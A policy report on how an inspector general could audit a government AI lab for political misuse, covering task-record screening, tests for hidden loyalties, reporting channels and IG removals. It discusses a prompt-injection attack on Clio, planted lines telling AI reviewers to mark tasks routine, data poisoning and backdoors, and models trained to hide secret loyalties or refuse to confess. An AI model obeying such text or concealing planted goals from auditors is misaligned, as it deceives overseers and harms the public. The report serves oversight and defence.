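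That is a good result, but the judge would make a poor screen on its own. Biased answers were common in the test, since roughly 100 of the 159 examples had failed the experts' neutrality test, and the judge was still wrong about 15 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged 15 percent of a million innocent tasks, it would raise 150,000 false alarms. The lab could reduce this number by first setting aside tasks unrelated to politics. If that left 20,000 tasks, the judge would wrongly flag about 3,000, which would still take 750 hours to read.

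The judge also measures the wrong thing for an IG. Under Forum AI's rules, a model that argues one side because the user asked it to counts as neutral, and a refusal counts as a failure. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but if an aide at a government lab asked for an attack on a senator and the model wrote it faithfully, the exchange would pass. The IG needs to judge the request itself, so the OIG would have to write its own standards and label its own examples.

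The way it asks the question also matters. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models scored the political leaning of news sentences. Their agreement with human labels, measured by macro-F1 (the average of F1 over the categories), averaged 0.58 on a 3-point scale and 0.48 on a 21-point scale. Individual results ranged from 0.34 to 0.65. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, which described the outlet and not the sentence. Adding a written rubric lowered agreement for every model.

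Forum AI's rules improved its judge, which seems to conflict with that finding. The rules probably helped because the company kept correcting the judge against examples that experts had labelled. When Goldfarb and colleagues let two AI coding agents write their own rubrics for source quality without such labels, one agreed with the experts about bad sources hardly more often than chance. An OIG should therefore ask its model for a simple answer, such as "official", "unclear" or "improper", and focus on having reviewers whom both parties trust label a few hundred examples.

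### Clustering

Clustering groups similar tasks without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the best-documented system, Anthropic's Clio. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and uses these to group similar summaries. Another model gives each group a title, and a further check removes titles that reveal anything private. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations.

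In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics Anthropic knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a million tasks would cost roughly $500. Anthropic used Clio before the 2024 US elections. A model first picked out conversations about US politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff looked more closely at suspicious groups. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

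The normal version of Clio would be nearly useless to an IG because it discards any group that comes from only a few accounts. This protects individuals but would also delete a single appointee's 248 searches. Anthropic turns that protection off for its own safety investigations and lets a few authorized staff trace groups back to accounts. The OIG would need that version. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for spotting rare behaviour, cannot settle what a user intended, and cannot prove that something did not happen.

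Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR put their own questions to about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic (2026) found that a badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that had worked when the researchers tested them on public chats failed on the real data. An OIG could catch such errors by reading a few dozen tasks in each group.

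An IG should not accept clusters prepared by the lab. According to the pilot's appendix, Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster by hand before outside researchers received anything. This was a sensible precaution for a company protecting its customers, but at a government lab it would let the lab choose what the auditors see, as with the data extract.

The privacy protections can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by inserting specially written chats. The chats landed in the same group as an invented patient's conversation and instructed the summarizing model to reveal the patient's illness. The attack worked in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic says an outside audit of its pilot could not identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker.

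The same trick could work against an OIG, because the people under review write part of the text in the task records. One of them could add a line telling any AI reader to mark the task as routine. The OIG should let its screening model return only a category and a score, and should run a plain keyword search for text addressed to a reviewer. Such a line would also be strong evidence of the user's wrongful intent.

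### Matched requests

Auditors can match each politician in the task records with a counterpart from another party, such as the other candidate in the same race, and check whether the office did the same work on both.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues gave models identical requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and compared the answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. The researchers argue that each choice may be defensible on its own, so the bias shows only across many pairs. Similarly, if an office briefed its leaders a little more harshly on one party's bills, the bias would probably show only across many briefings.

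When an office has run only a few searches, however, an uneven split may be due to chance. If an office ran 12 searches on one party's politicians and 3 on the other's, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. An IG who checked 200 such offices would expect about seven to show a split like this even if none had done anything wrong. Auditors can use the comparison to decide which offices to examine, but publishing it as a finding would be unfair.

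### Unusual behaviour and tips

Auditors can also ignore the content and look for users who behave unlike their colleagues, such as a press officer whose agent opens farm-loan files. Unusual hours are a weaker clue at an AI lab than at a bank, because agents do legitimate work all night. The time someone wrote an agent's instructions is more informative than the time the agent ran. Nobody appears to have published error rates for this method in detecting political misuse either.

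Tips avoid much of the base-rate problem, because a colleague who complains has usually seen something. If one tip in ten were real, auditors would find almost six times as many real cases per tip as per flag in the example above. But as the first IRS audit showed, a tip about one party should lead auditors to run the same search on the other.

How well each method works depends on the kind of misuse, as two invented cases show.

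| Method | An aide's agent searches every night for a Senate candidate's debts | An employee makes one search for a former spouse's address |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Finds it if the instructions name the candidate | Misses it, because the spouse is on no list |
| AI classifier | Probably finds it, unless the stated purpose is convincing | May find it if the prompt mentions the relationship |
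| Clustering | Finds a group of similar tasks, if small groups are kept | Misses it |
| Matched requests | Finds no similar search on the opponent | Does not apply |
| Unusual behaviour | May miss it among other scheduled jobs | May find it if the job does not involve address files |
| Tips | Finds it only if a colleague notices | The former spouse may complain |

An OIG would do best to run the keyword search and the classifier on every task, and use the other methods to decide which flags to read first. Personal misuse may need a separate check, such as checking the people named in the task records against users' listed relatives and former addresses. Security clearance files contain much of that information, but using them this way would be intrusive, so Congress should decide whether to allow it.

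### Whether AI judges are politically biased

If an IG's screen were harder on one party, the audit would itself be partisan. Published evidence suggests that AI judges disagree more about how much bias to report than about its direction.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four models to rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 politicians covered by both encyclopedias. DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25 percent neutral. But the models seldom called the same article biased in opposite directions, and all four, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human readers, so the four models could share a bias.

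The number of flags therefore depends largely on which model the IG uses. An OIG that tried several models and kept the one with the most convenient total could report almost any number. It should choose the model and the threshold before it sees any results, and record both.

Models tend to lean left on political questionnaires, but their scores are a poor guide to how they will screen task records. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a well-known political quiz to eight open models in 300 different set-ups. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the results changed with the wording, the language and the answer format. When Debevc and colleagues told the models to adopt a political persona and then detect hate speech, the persona mattered less than the size of the model or the group that the speech attacked.

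Names may influence an AI judge more directly. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models rated a text differently depending on who they were told had written it. But *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compared models' answers to requests that differed only in the country named, found that hiding the countries' names from the AI judge changed its scores only slightly. In that study, a second model also repeated the scoring, and two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. An OIG could run all of these checks with few resources.

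The most direct check is to test the screen on invented cases. Suppose the OIG writes 100 improper searches on Democratic senators, then changes only the names and parties to make a matching set on Republicans. The screen flags 92 of the searches on Democrats and 80 of those on Republicans. In 16 pairs it flags only one version, and in 14 of those it flags the search on the Democrat. An even-handed screen would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, less than once in 200 tests. After such a result, the OIG should fix or replace the screen before using it on anyone.

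Invented cases are also the only practical way to learn what the screen misses, because missed misuses are too rare to find by random sampling. In the example with 20 misuses, two would remain among almost a million unflagged tasks, and a random sample of 1,000 of those tasks would have about a 0.2 percent chance of including one. If the screen caught 45 of 50 invented cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 percent. The test could also overstate the catch rate if real offenders are more inventive than the auditors who write the cases.

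### Misuse in innocent pieces

An aide who knows about the screen could divide the work among colleagues. One asks a model to list the companies registered at an address, another asks it to summarize court filings against them, and a third asks it to total their federal loans. None of the prompts names the candidate who owns the companies, and none would look improper to a reviewer.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio could miss misuse spread over several requests. Three different questions, for example, would not form a cluster. Clio has detected a cruder version, in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but there were many similar ones.

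The OIG could instead organize the records by target. It would use company registers to link each file that a model opened to the people it concerns, then count how many separate tasks involved each candidate. This index would itself be a guide to what the government holds on every politician, so it should contain only counts and record numbers, cover declared candidates and office-holders, and stay on the OIG's own machines.

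### A lawful purpose recorded falsely

A user can also enter an acceptable but false reason in the purpose field, so the auditor should look for other evidence that would exist if the reason were true. An ethics check on a senator's family business would normally have a referral, a file in the ethics office and a result that stayed there. If the user entered "ethics check" but the ethics office knows nothing about it and the output went to a private address, the reason is probably false.

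Vague reasons such as "background" are harder to disprove, so the lab could make the gateway reject them for tasks that concern a candidate. Before treating a reason that does not match the task as evidence of misuse, the auditor should check how often that user gives wrong reasons for routine tasks.

### An agent that takes the steps itself

Suppose an official tells an agent to "prepare the secretary for Thursday's hearing". On its own, the agent searches government files for a hostile committee member's debts and adds them to the briefing. The output looks like opposition research, but the official never asked for it.

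The OIG could test this explanation by running the same instruction again with the same model version, the same system prompt and a copy of the data, while preventing the agent from sending anything outside. If the agent looked up the member's debts in 60 of 100 runs, the official's account is believable and the lab has a faulty agent. If it never did so in 100 runs, its true rate is probably below 3 percent, and the auditor should look for an instruction that is missing from the record. Results would be less clear if the agent had a memory of earlier conversations that the lab had not saved.

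The official's later conduct matters as much as the instruction. An official who deleted the page and reported the problem did nothing wrong, but one who read it, used it at the hearing and left the same agent running for the next hearing has adopted the agent's choice.

### Official work that helps a party

The hardest tasks to classify are those with both a real official purpose and a real partisan benefit. Comparing how each party's requests were treated helps, but it seldom settles the matter. For example, congressional Democrats have accused the Trump administration of politicizing FEMA, citing a March 2026 media report. According to Government Executive, the report found that the president had approved 89 percent of disaster funding requests from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators, and 23 percent of those from states with Democratic leadership. That gap would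 not prove bias unless the requests involved similar damage, which somebody would have to check.

If a lab's model had drafted the recommendations, the OIG could test it more thoroughly than it could test a human adviser, by resubmitting each request with only the state's name and its politicians changed. If the advice changed, the political bias came from the model or its instructions. If the advice stayed the same but officials overrode it mostly for one party's states, the OIG would examine those overrides. The officials' reasons might still be lawful, since a president has wide discretion over disaster aid.

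No such test exists for speeches, briefings and press material. An IG could compare the task records from one October with those from another and still not know which purpose the work served, as with the press office's defence of the tariff policy.

### Proving intent

Investigators usually prove intent with several pieces of evidence that together have no good innocent explanation. The user's successive prompts may be the best evidence. Suppose an appointee makes a proper request for a summary of a senator's record on farm loans. The model returns her votes, her bills and a loan to her brother. The appointee then writes, "Drop the bills, find more on the brother, and keep it short enough for an ad." The gateway records that last instruction, whereas the appointee might have given it to a human assistant aloud, leaving no record.

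False explanations are also strong evidence. According to The Washington Times, the Office of Special Counsel concluded that Marn'i Washington, a FEMA crew leader, had misled a manager who asked about her orders. She said she had told her crew to avoid homes with signs such as "no trespassing", but her messages told them to avoid homes advertising Trump. The investigators also found no reports of safety concerns at Trump homes in the area. That finding is weaker evidence because FEMA then had no formal system for reporting threats, a former senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer. The official also said that Washington did not feel safe and had received little guidance. She may have been both frightened and misleading, so her motive is less certain than the fact that she gave the order.

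The IG would also look for proof that the user knew the rule. A signed training record helps, but a record that the user asked for approval and was refused is much stronger evidence. Concealment, such as running the task through a colleague's account, also counts. Delivery of the output to a campaign shows who was meant to benefit, unless the user can explain it.

How much evidence the IG needs depends on the consequence. To dismiss an employee for misconduct, an agency generally has to show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. A prosecutor has to identify a criminal law that the conduct broke and prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the main federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database. An official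 with a valid account at an AI lab would have the same defence. The Hatch Act would not apply to a president or vice president.

Falsifying a record may be easier to prosecute than the misuse itself, because the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to help a party. In the telephone case, the engineer's manager changed the recorded purpose to "ethics check" four weeks after the task ran. If the manager knew this was untrue and made the change to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that had not yet started, the change was a felony with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

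## Testing whether the model itself has been altered to favour someone

Searching the task records can reveal people who asked a model for something improper, but it would probably miss a model that favours a politician without being asked. Suppose 300 analysts use the lab's model to help choose which federal contractors to audit, and someone has trained it to rate a company slightly riskier if its owners gave money to the opposing party. Every task record would show an honest analyst, an official purpose and a plausible answer. An official could get the same effect by adding a sentence to the system prompt or slipping examples into the training data for the next version. The IG therefore has to audit the model as well as its users.

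### Open slant and hidden loyalty

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a hidden loyalty as both deliberate and undisclosed. A press office's system prompt might tell the model to present the administration's tariff policy in the best light, but anyone who reads the prompt can see that slant. Models also pick up political leanings from the text they learn from, without anyone intending it.

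Someone who plants an ordinary backdoor in a model chooses a trigger, such as a phrase, and the model's response to it. With a secret loyalty, they choose only a goal, such as advancing one leader's interests, and the model works out what serves that goal in each situation, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. An auditor then has no fixed phrase or output to look for.

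Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider general political bias the least worrying result of tampering, because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. They say simple backdoors are already feasible. They thought the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence needed for the most sophisticated loyalties, but might acquire both soon.

An auditor may not be able to tell from a model's behaviour alone whether anyone intended it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving opinions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, had looked for the views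 of its company and owner. If so, nobody had planned the behaviour, but an auditor who saw only the answers could not have known that.

### Comparing the weights with the approved version

The OIG would first establish which model the lab is running. When the lab approves a version, it should send the OIG the hashes of the weight files. An OIG engineer can later hash the files on the machines that serve users and look for any that differ.

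Innocent differences are common because labs often run a compressed copy of a model to save memory. The lab should also register the hash of each compressed copy, along with the program that made it, so that the OIG can repeat the compression.

A match can also mislead, because an engineer can fine-tune a model without changing its main weight files. The engineer instead trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, which the server loads alongside them. The test models described below were made with adapters. An auditor who hashed only the main files would still find a match, so the OIG needs a list of everything the server loads, including any software that sends certain users to a different model.

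The OIG should check every server. If 10 of the lab's 1,000 servers ran an altered copy of the model, perhaps the ones used by a few senior officials, a random check of 50 would miss all 10 about 60 percent of the time. A program can do the checks, so covering all 1,000 on an unannounced date takes little extra work.

### Tracing each training run and system prompt

If someone planted a loyalty in the model before the lab approved it, the hashes will still match, so the auditor has to trace the model's history. The hashes in the lab's fine-tuning records should show that each run started from the weights the previous run produced. If version 14 started from weights that no record mentions, somebody trained the model without recording it.

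For each training run, the auditor identifies who requested it, who approved it and whether the approver had the authority. She also checks that the hash of the data used matches the hash of the data the approver saw. Otherwise a technician could get approval for a harmless set of a million examples and add 2,000 more afterwards.

If a company supplied the lab's first model, it may never have shared the training data, which would leave a gap at the start of the model's history. Even the company cannot vouch for everything it collected from the internet. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the text let users get around the model's safety limits. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600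 million to 13 billion parameters.

System prompts are much easier to read and to change. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed its prompt without authorization and got around the company's review process. Users noticed quickly because the replies were absurd, but a subtler change might have gone unnoticed for months.

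A program can list every distinct system prompt in the month's 4 million task records and compare the list with the approved versions. Any prompt missing from the approved list needs an explanation, even if it was in use for only an hour. Staff should then read the approved prompts, looking especially for instructions that apply only to certain people or subjects.

### Measuring political slant

The OIG can measure the model's slant with pairs of requests that differ only in the party or politician named, as it did to test its own screen for bias. Reviewers then compare how often the model refuses, how many caveats it adds and how strong its arguments are.

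Most models will show some slant even if nobody has tampered with them, so the IG should compare versions of the model. For example, the OIG could write 500 pairs of requests, each asking for critical briefings on two comparable senators, and run them on the version approved in March and the one running in October.

| Version | Treated alike | Harsher on the Democrat | Harsher on the Republican |
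|---|---|---|---|
| March | 440 | 31 | 29 |
| October | 430 | 52 | 18 |

The March result is about what chance would produce, but a split as lopsided as October's would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. The OIG can then run October's weights with March's system prompt, and March's weights with October's prompt. If October's weights produce the harshness, the auditors should examine the training runs between the two dates. If October's prompt produces it, they should read the changes to the prompt.

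The shift could still have an innocent cause. The October model may have learned from newer articles, in a year when several Democratic senators were in trouble. An accurate briefing on a senator convicted of fraud should be harsher than one on a senator with no conviction, so some of the pairs should use invented senators with identical records. But pairs of invented senators cannot reveal a loyalty to a real person, and neither kind of pair will reveal a loyalty that affects the model only in circumstances the auditors did not think of.

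### What the federal neutrality rules ask for

An IG also needs a rule to measure the model against. The nearest one is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, July 2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

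That wording distinguishes open slant from hidden loyalty quite well. A model that a developer had secretly trained to protect the president would break the rule, but a partisan system prompt that every user could read might not, in which case the IG would have to rely on the Hatch Act or the lab's own statute.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order in December 2025, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for four things:

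- its acceptable use policy
- summary documents about the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased outputs

They may also ask for system prompts, any changes a reseller has made, and the results of bias tests, such as paired political questions. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding the model's weights.

These rules would hardly bind a government AI lab. They are mandatory for models that agencies buy, but an agency that builds its own model only has to consider applying them, although OMB "expects" it to document the model's training, evaluation and built-in controls. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The guidance also lapses on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. A lab that trained its own models and ran them on secret networks could ignore most of the guidance,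 so Congress would have to write the requirement into the lab's statute.

Agencies spent much of 2026 putting the neutrality rules into their contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to include them in purchases of language models. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon memo of October 20 called compliance mandatory and supplied template wording that each part of the department could adapt. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, instead cut most of the neutrality language from its own AI clause.

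The shortened clause, mandatory since October 19, still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for political misuse than the earlier drafts. The June draft would have let the government use undisclosed tests, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. An IG would also need to keep test questions secret, because a lab that knew them could train its model to pass.

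The order itself is politically disputed. It lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts of an ideology it blames for distorting AI, and many Democrats would call that partisan. OMB's version of the neutrality rule leaves out the order's reference to diversity programs. An IG could stay out of that argument by enforcing only the ban on deliberate, undisclosed slant.

The rule could also be used to hide favouritism. An appointee could approve a fine-tuning run "to remove ideological bias" and use it to make the model favour one party. The paperwork would be in order, but comparing the model's answers to paired questions before and after the run would show the change.

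### Searching for a hidden loyalty

Three experiments give some idea of how often auditors find something that a developer has deliberately hidden in a model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the automated judges used in its training, even by means its developers would not want, and to conceal this. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result is clear, but it comes from only four teams and one model.

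Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They gave an open model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, producing 56 models in all. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each one 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. One correct guess counted as success, which is generous.

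Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied the situation closest to the one an IG would face. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of conversations that met both conditions. They almost never did it for a different politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

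| Experiment | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Conversation only | The one team failed |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Weights and training data as well | All three teams succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The hardest models, average across tools | 22.2% succeeded |
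| Lamerton and Roger | Outputs, without knowing whom the model served | 0% of replies revealed the loyalty |
| Lamerton and Roger | Outputs, knowing the politician's name | 0 to 17% of replies revealed it |

Access to the weights helped less consistently than the Anthropic study might suggest. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals helped somewhat with the easier models and slightly hurt with those trained hardest not to reveal their hidden behaviour. The best tools used only the model's outputs, but they needed more than a chat window because they wrote the start of the model's reply or fed it raw text outside the usual chat format. An IG should ask for this access as well as the weights.

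Training data was the most useful evidence in the loyalty experiment. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with harmless ones and had another model rate 100 random examples for concern. When one example in eight was planted, five of the seven that got the top rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three that got the top rating was planted. The counts are small, but they suggest that the rating model caught roughly 40 percent of the planted examples and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the others.

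At those rates, the 2,000 examples hidden among a million would produce about 800 correct flags and 20,000 false ones. Sorting the flagged examples by the names they mention would probably expose the pattern quickly, since hundreds would favour the same person. Planting a loyalty also takes a lot of material. A simple backdoor worked fully after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed a file of about 60,000. However, other researchers have found ways to pass on traits through training data in which an auditor would see nothing wrong.

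Knowing whom to suspect also helped Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who made some progress only when they knew the politician's name. They made none when they knew only what circumstances triggered the loyalty. An IG could guess the likely names, such as the president, the lab's director and the leading candidates. Testing 30 people in 50 circumstances, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 30,000 conversations. A program could run these, but nobody can list every circumstance.

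The IG would also have to guard against false accusations. When the auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits before any tampering and in 40 percent after it. An auditor without the original model for comparison could have wrongly concluded that an untampered model had been altered. Swapping in other politicians' names is a better check. In a separate test on the mid-sized model, 18 percent of replies looked loyal to the politician it had been altered to favour, against 4 to 8 percent for four others. Confessions are unreliable too, because one AuditBench tool that pushed models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have.

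These success rates may understate what a real audit would achieve, because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model and a stronger one might do better. They may also overstate it, because the researchers added each behaviour through brief extra training, which can leave clearer traces than a loyalty that developed throughout training. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

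### What the inspector general could say afterwards

An IG with full access could establish with near certainty which weights, adapters and system prompts the lab was running on the day of the inspection, and whether they were the approved ones. If the records were complete, she could also name the people who requested and approved each change since the lab received its first model. She could report, with a margin of error, how differently the model treated the two parties on the questions her staff asked.

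An inspector general could not certify that the model had no hidden loyalty, but she could measure how often her search method finds one. Her machine-learning staff, probably with outside help, could plant loyalties in 20 practice models and have colleagues look for them. If the colleagues found 12, the method's true detection rate would plausibly lie between 36 and 81 percent. If she initially thought there was a 2 percent chance that someone had tampered with the lab's model, finding nothing would lower that to about 0.8 percent with a method that catches 60 percent of loyalties, but only to about 1.6 percent with one that catches 22 percent.

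She could then report that her staff had tested the model for loyalty to 30 named people and found none, using a method that had detected 12 of 20 planted loyalties. If they did find a loyalty, the model's behaviour alone would not be enough to accuse anyone. She would also need the training examples or the prompt that caused it, and a record of who put them there.

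## Reporting the findings, and continuing if the inspector general is removed

An IG who has proved partisan use of a lab's models cannot punish anyone or switch a model off. The finding matters only if people with those powers read it, and most official channels for reporting it to them run through the agency she audited.

### From the finding to Congress and the public

Auditing standards require the IG to ask the responsible officials for their views before she publishes, and OIGs commonly allow about 30 days. This protects innocent people, because the lab may be able to explain a tasking that looked improper. It also tells the people involved what she has found. They can ask for more time or dispute details, but they can't block the report, because auditors may publish without the officials' comments if they don't arrive within a reasonable period.

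| Channel | Deadline | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report to the agency | Usually about 30 days for comments | Officials ask for more time or dispute details |
| Classification review | None | The office that owns the secret decides when it has finished |
| Final report to the agency head | The OIG posts it online within three days, unless secrecy rules forbid it | A new IG leaves the report in draft |
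| Semiannual report | The head sends it to Congress within 30 days | The next one may be months away |
| Seven-day letter | The head sends it to Congress within seven days | The head may be the suspect |
| Referral to the Attorney General | The IG must refer a suspected crime promptly; prosecutors have no deadline | Prosecutors ask the OIG to wait, or never answer |

Suppose the OIG confirms on October 10 of an election year that a political appointee's aide set up the agent that searched 248 times for a Senate candidate's debts and lawsuits. A 30-day comment period would end on November 9, after the election. The finding would go into the semiannual report for the six months ending the next March 31, which the IG must send to the lab's head by April 30 and the head must send to Congress by May 30. Only the seven-day letter would be sure to reach Congress before the election.

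It is less clear that the IG should send the letter shortly before an election, because an accusation in October can sway voters even if it later turns out to be unfounded. In 2016, 11 days before the election, FBI director James Comey told Congress that the bureau had found more emails that might bear on its Hillary Clinton inquiry. The emails did not change the bureau's conclusion, and the Justice Department's IG later criticized his decision to tell Congress. An IG at an AI lab could limit her letter to what the records prove, such as the number of searches, the account that started them and the address that received the results, and leave the question of motive for the full report.

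A referral to prosecutors can slow every other channel, because prosecutors often ask an OIG to hold its report until they have decided on charges. Misuse that breaks only the Hatch Act goes to the Office of Special Counsel, which takes most cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) point out in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* that the president can now dismiss the board's members at will. If the offender is a Senate-confirmed appointee, as the lab's director probably would be, the special counsel sends the case to the president instead.

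### What the public can learn from a secret finding

For some classified reports, the public sees only a brief listing. On April 13, 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) listed an evaluation of the Military Sealift Command's support to the Navy in the western Pacific, giving its title and report number and noting that it contained classified information. A similar listing for an AI lab might prompt a senator to ask questions, although a bland title would prompt fewer questions.

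The IG could usually tell the public more than that. She might write, "Between August and October, one employee used the lab's models 248 times to collect information about a candidate for federal office, without an official purpose." That sentence reveals no source, target or technique. The lab might still object that the existence of the network or the program is secret, and sometimes it would be right.

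Executive orders on classification have long forbidden officials to classify information to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment, but the agency is the first to judge its own motives. An agency can severely restrict who reads a finding without breaking any obvious rule, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it limited one finding about airport security to 13 readers.

An IG can reduce the problem by writing the public summary first, from unclassified facts, and putting everything else in an annex for the intelligence committees. The lab's statute could give the reviewers 20 working days, after which the IG would publish the summary unless the director had told both parties' committee leaders which words were secret and why. Those leaders could read the whole report but could not lawfully discuss it in an interview. The Constitution protects members of Congress who reveal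 secrets in an official proceeding, as Senator Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but few members would do so.

### The firings of January 2025

President Trump removed 17 IGs on the night of January 24, 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, which summarizes the lawsuit that followed, the White House personnel office notified them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. An IG removed this way from an AI lab would also lose access to her evidence.

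Trump removed or replaced several IGs in 2020, which drew considerable attention in Congress (Garvey 2021, *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*). In some cases he explained only that he had lost confidence in them, much the same reason President Obama gave in 2009 for removing Gerald Walpin, the IG of the agency that runs AmeriCorps. Congress responded with a 2022 law that requires the president to give it 30 days' notice before removing an IG, along with "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted by Law & Crime from a later court ruling). Trump gave neither when he removed IGs in January 2025.

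Eight of the dismissed IGs sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. According to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, she reasoned that the plaintiffs had to show an injury that money could not repair, and they had lost the 30-day notice period. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the notice and remove them a month later. At an earlier hearing, she had also said that he might place them on leave in the meantime.

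Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. In July 2026, after that decision, she ordered both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and to hold a conference in the last full week of August. Nobody appears to have reported a final ruling since. If the plaintiffs win, they may receive little more than a month's pay, which would hardly deter a president who wanted to stop an audit.

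It is hard to say whether Trump wanted to stop particular audits. American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, an advocacy group's account, notes that the Defense Department's IG had opened a review of Elon Musk's company SpaceX a few months before the firings. But among the 17 IGs fired, some were bound to be investigating a friend of the president. Paul Martin's dismissal as IG of the foreign aid agency USAID is more suggestive. Trump fired him alone, in February, without giving a reason, after Martin's office had reported on the possible consequences of dismantling the agency.

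### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for inspectors general

In the related case *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that Congress may not require a president to have good cause for dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission makes rules for companies, judges cases against them and sues them. In the majority's view, anyone who uses the president's power in these ways must answer to the president. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed such protection since 1935.

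The ruling does not directly weaken the legal protections of a Senate-confirmed IG, because no law ever required good cause for removing one. It does seem to rule out a proposal by members of Congress to let a president remove an IG only for misconduct or a similar failing.

IGs arguably fall outside the ruling, because they make no rules, judge no cases and do not sue companies. The majority accepted that some offices carry no executive power, and it cited an earlier decision that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possibly just a help to Congress. An IG's reports to Congress fit that description fairly well. However, the majority also counted investigative powers as "quintessentially executive" when an agency uses them against private parties, and it added that Congress may not "foist" its own helpers on the president. A court would probably find that IGs hold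 executive power, since they work under an agency head, issue subpoenas to companies and employ agents who can make arrests.

The other legal protections around an IG's work do different things, and some look much safer than others.

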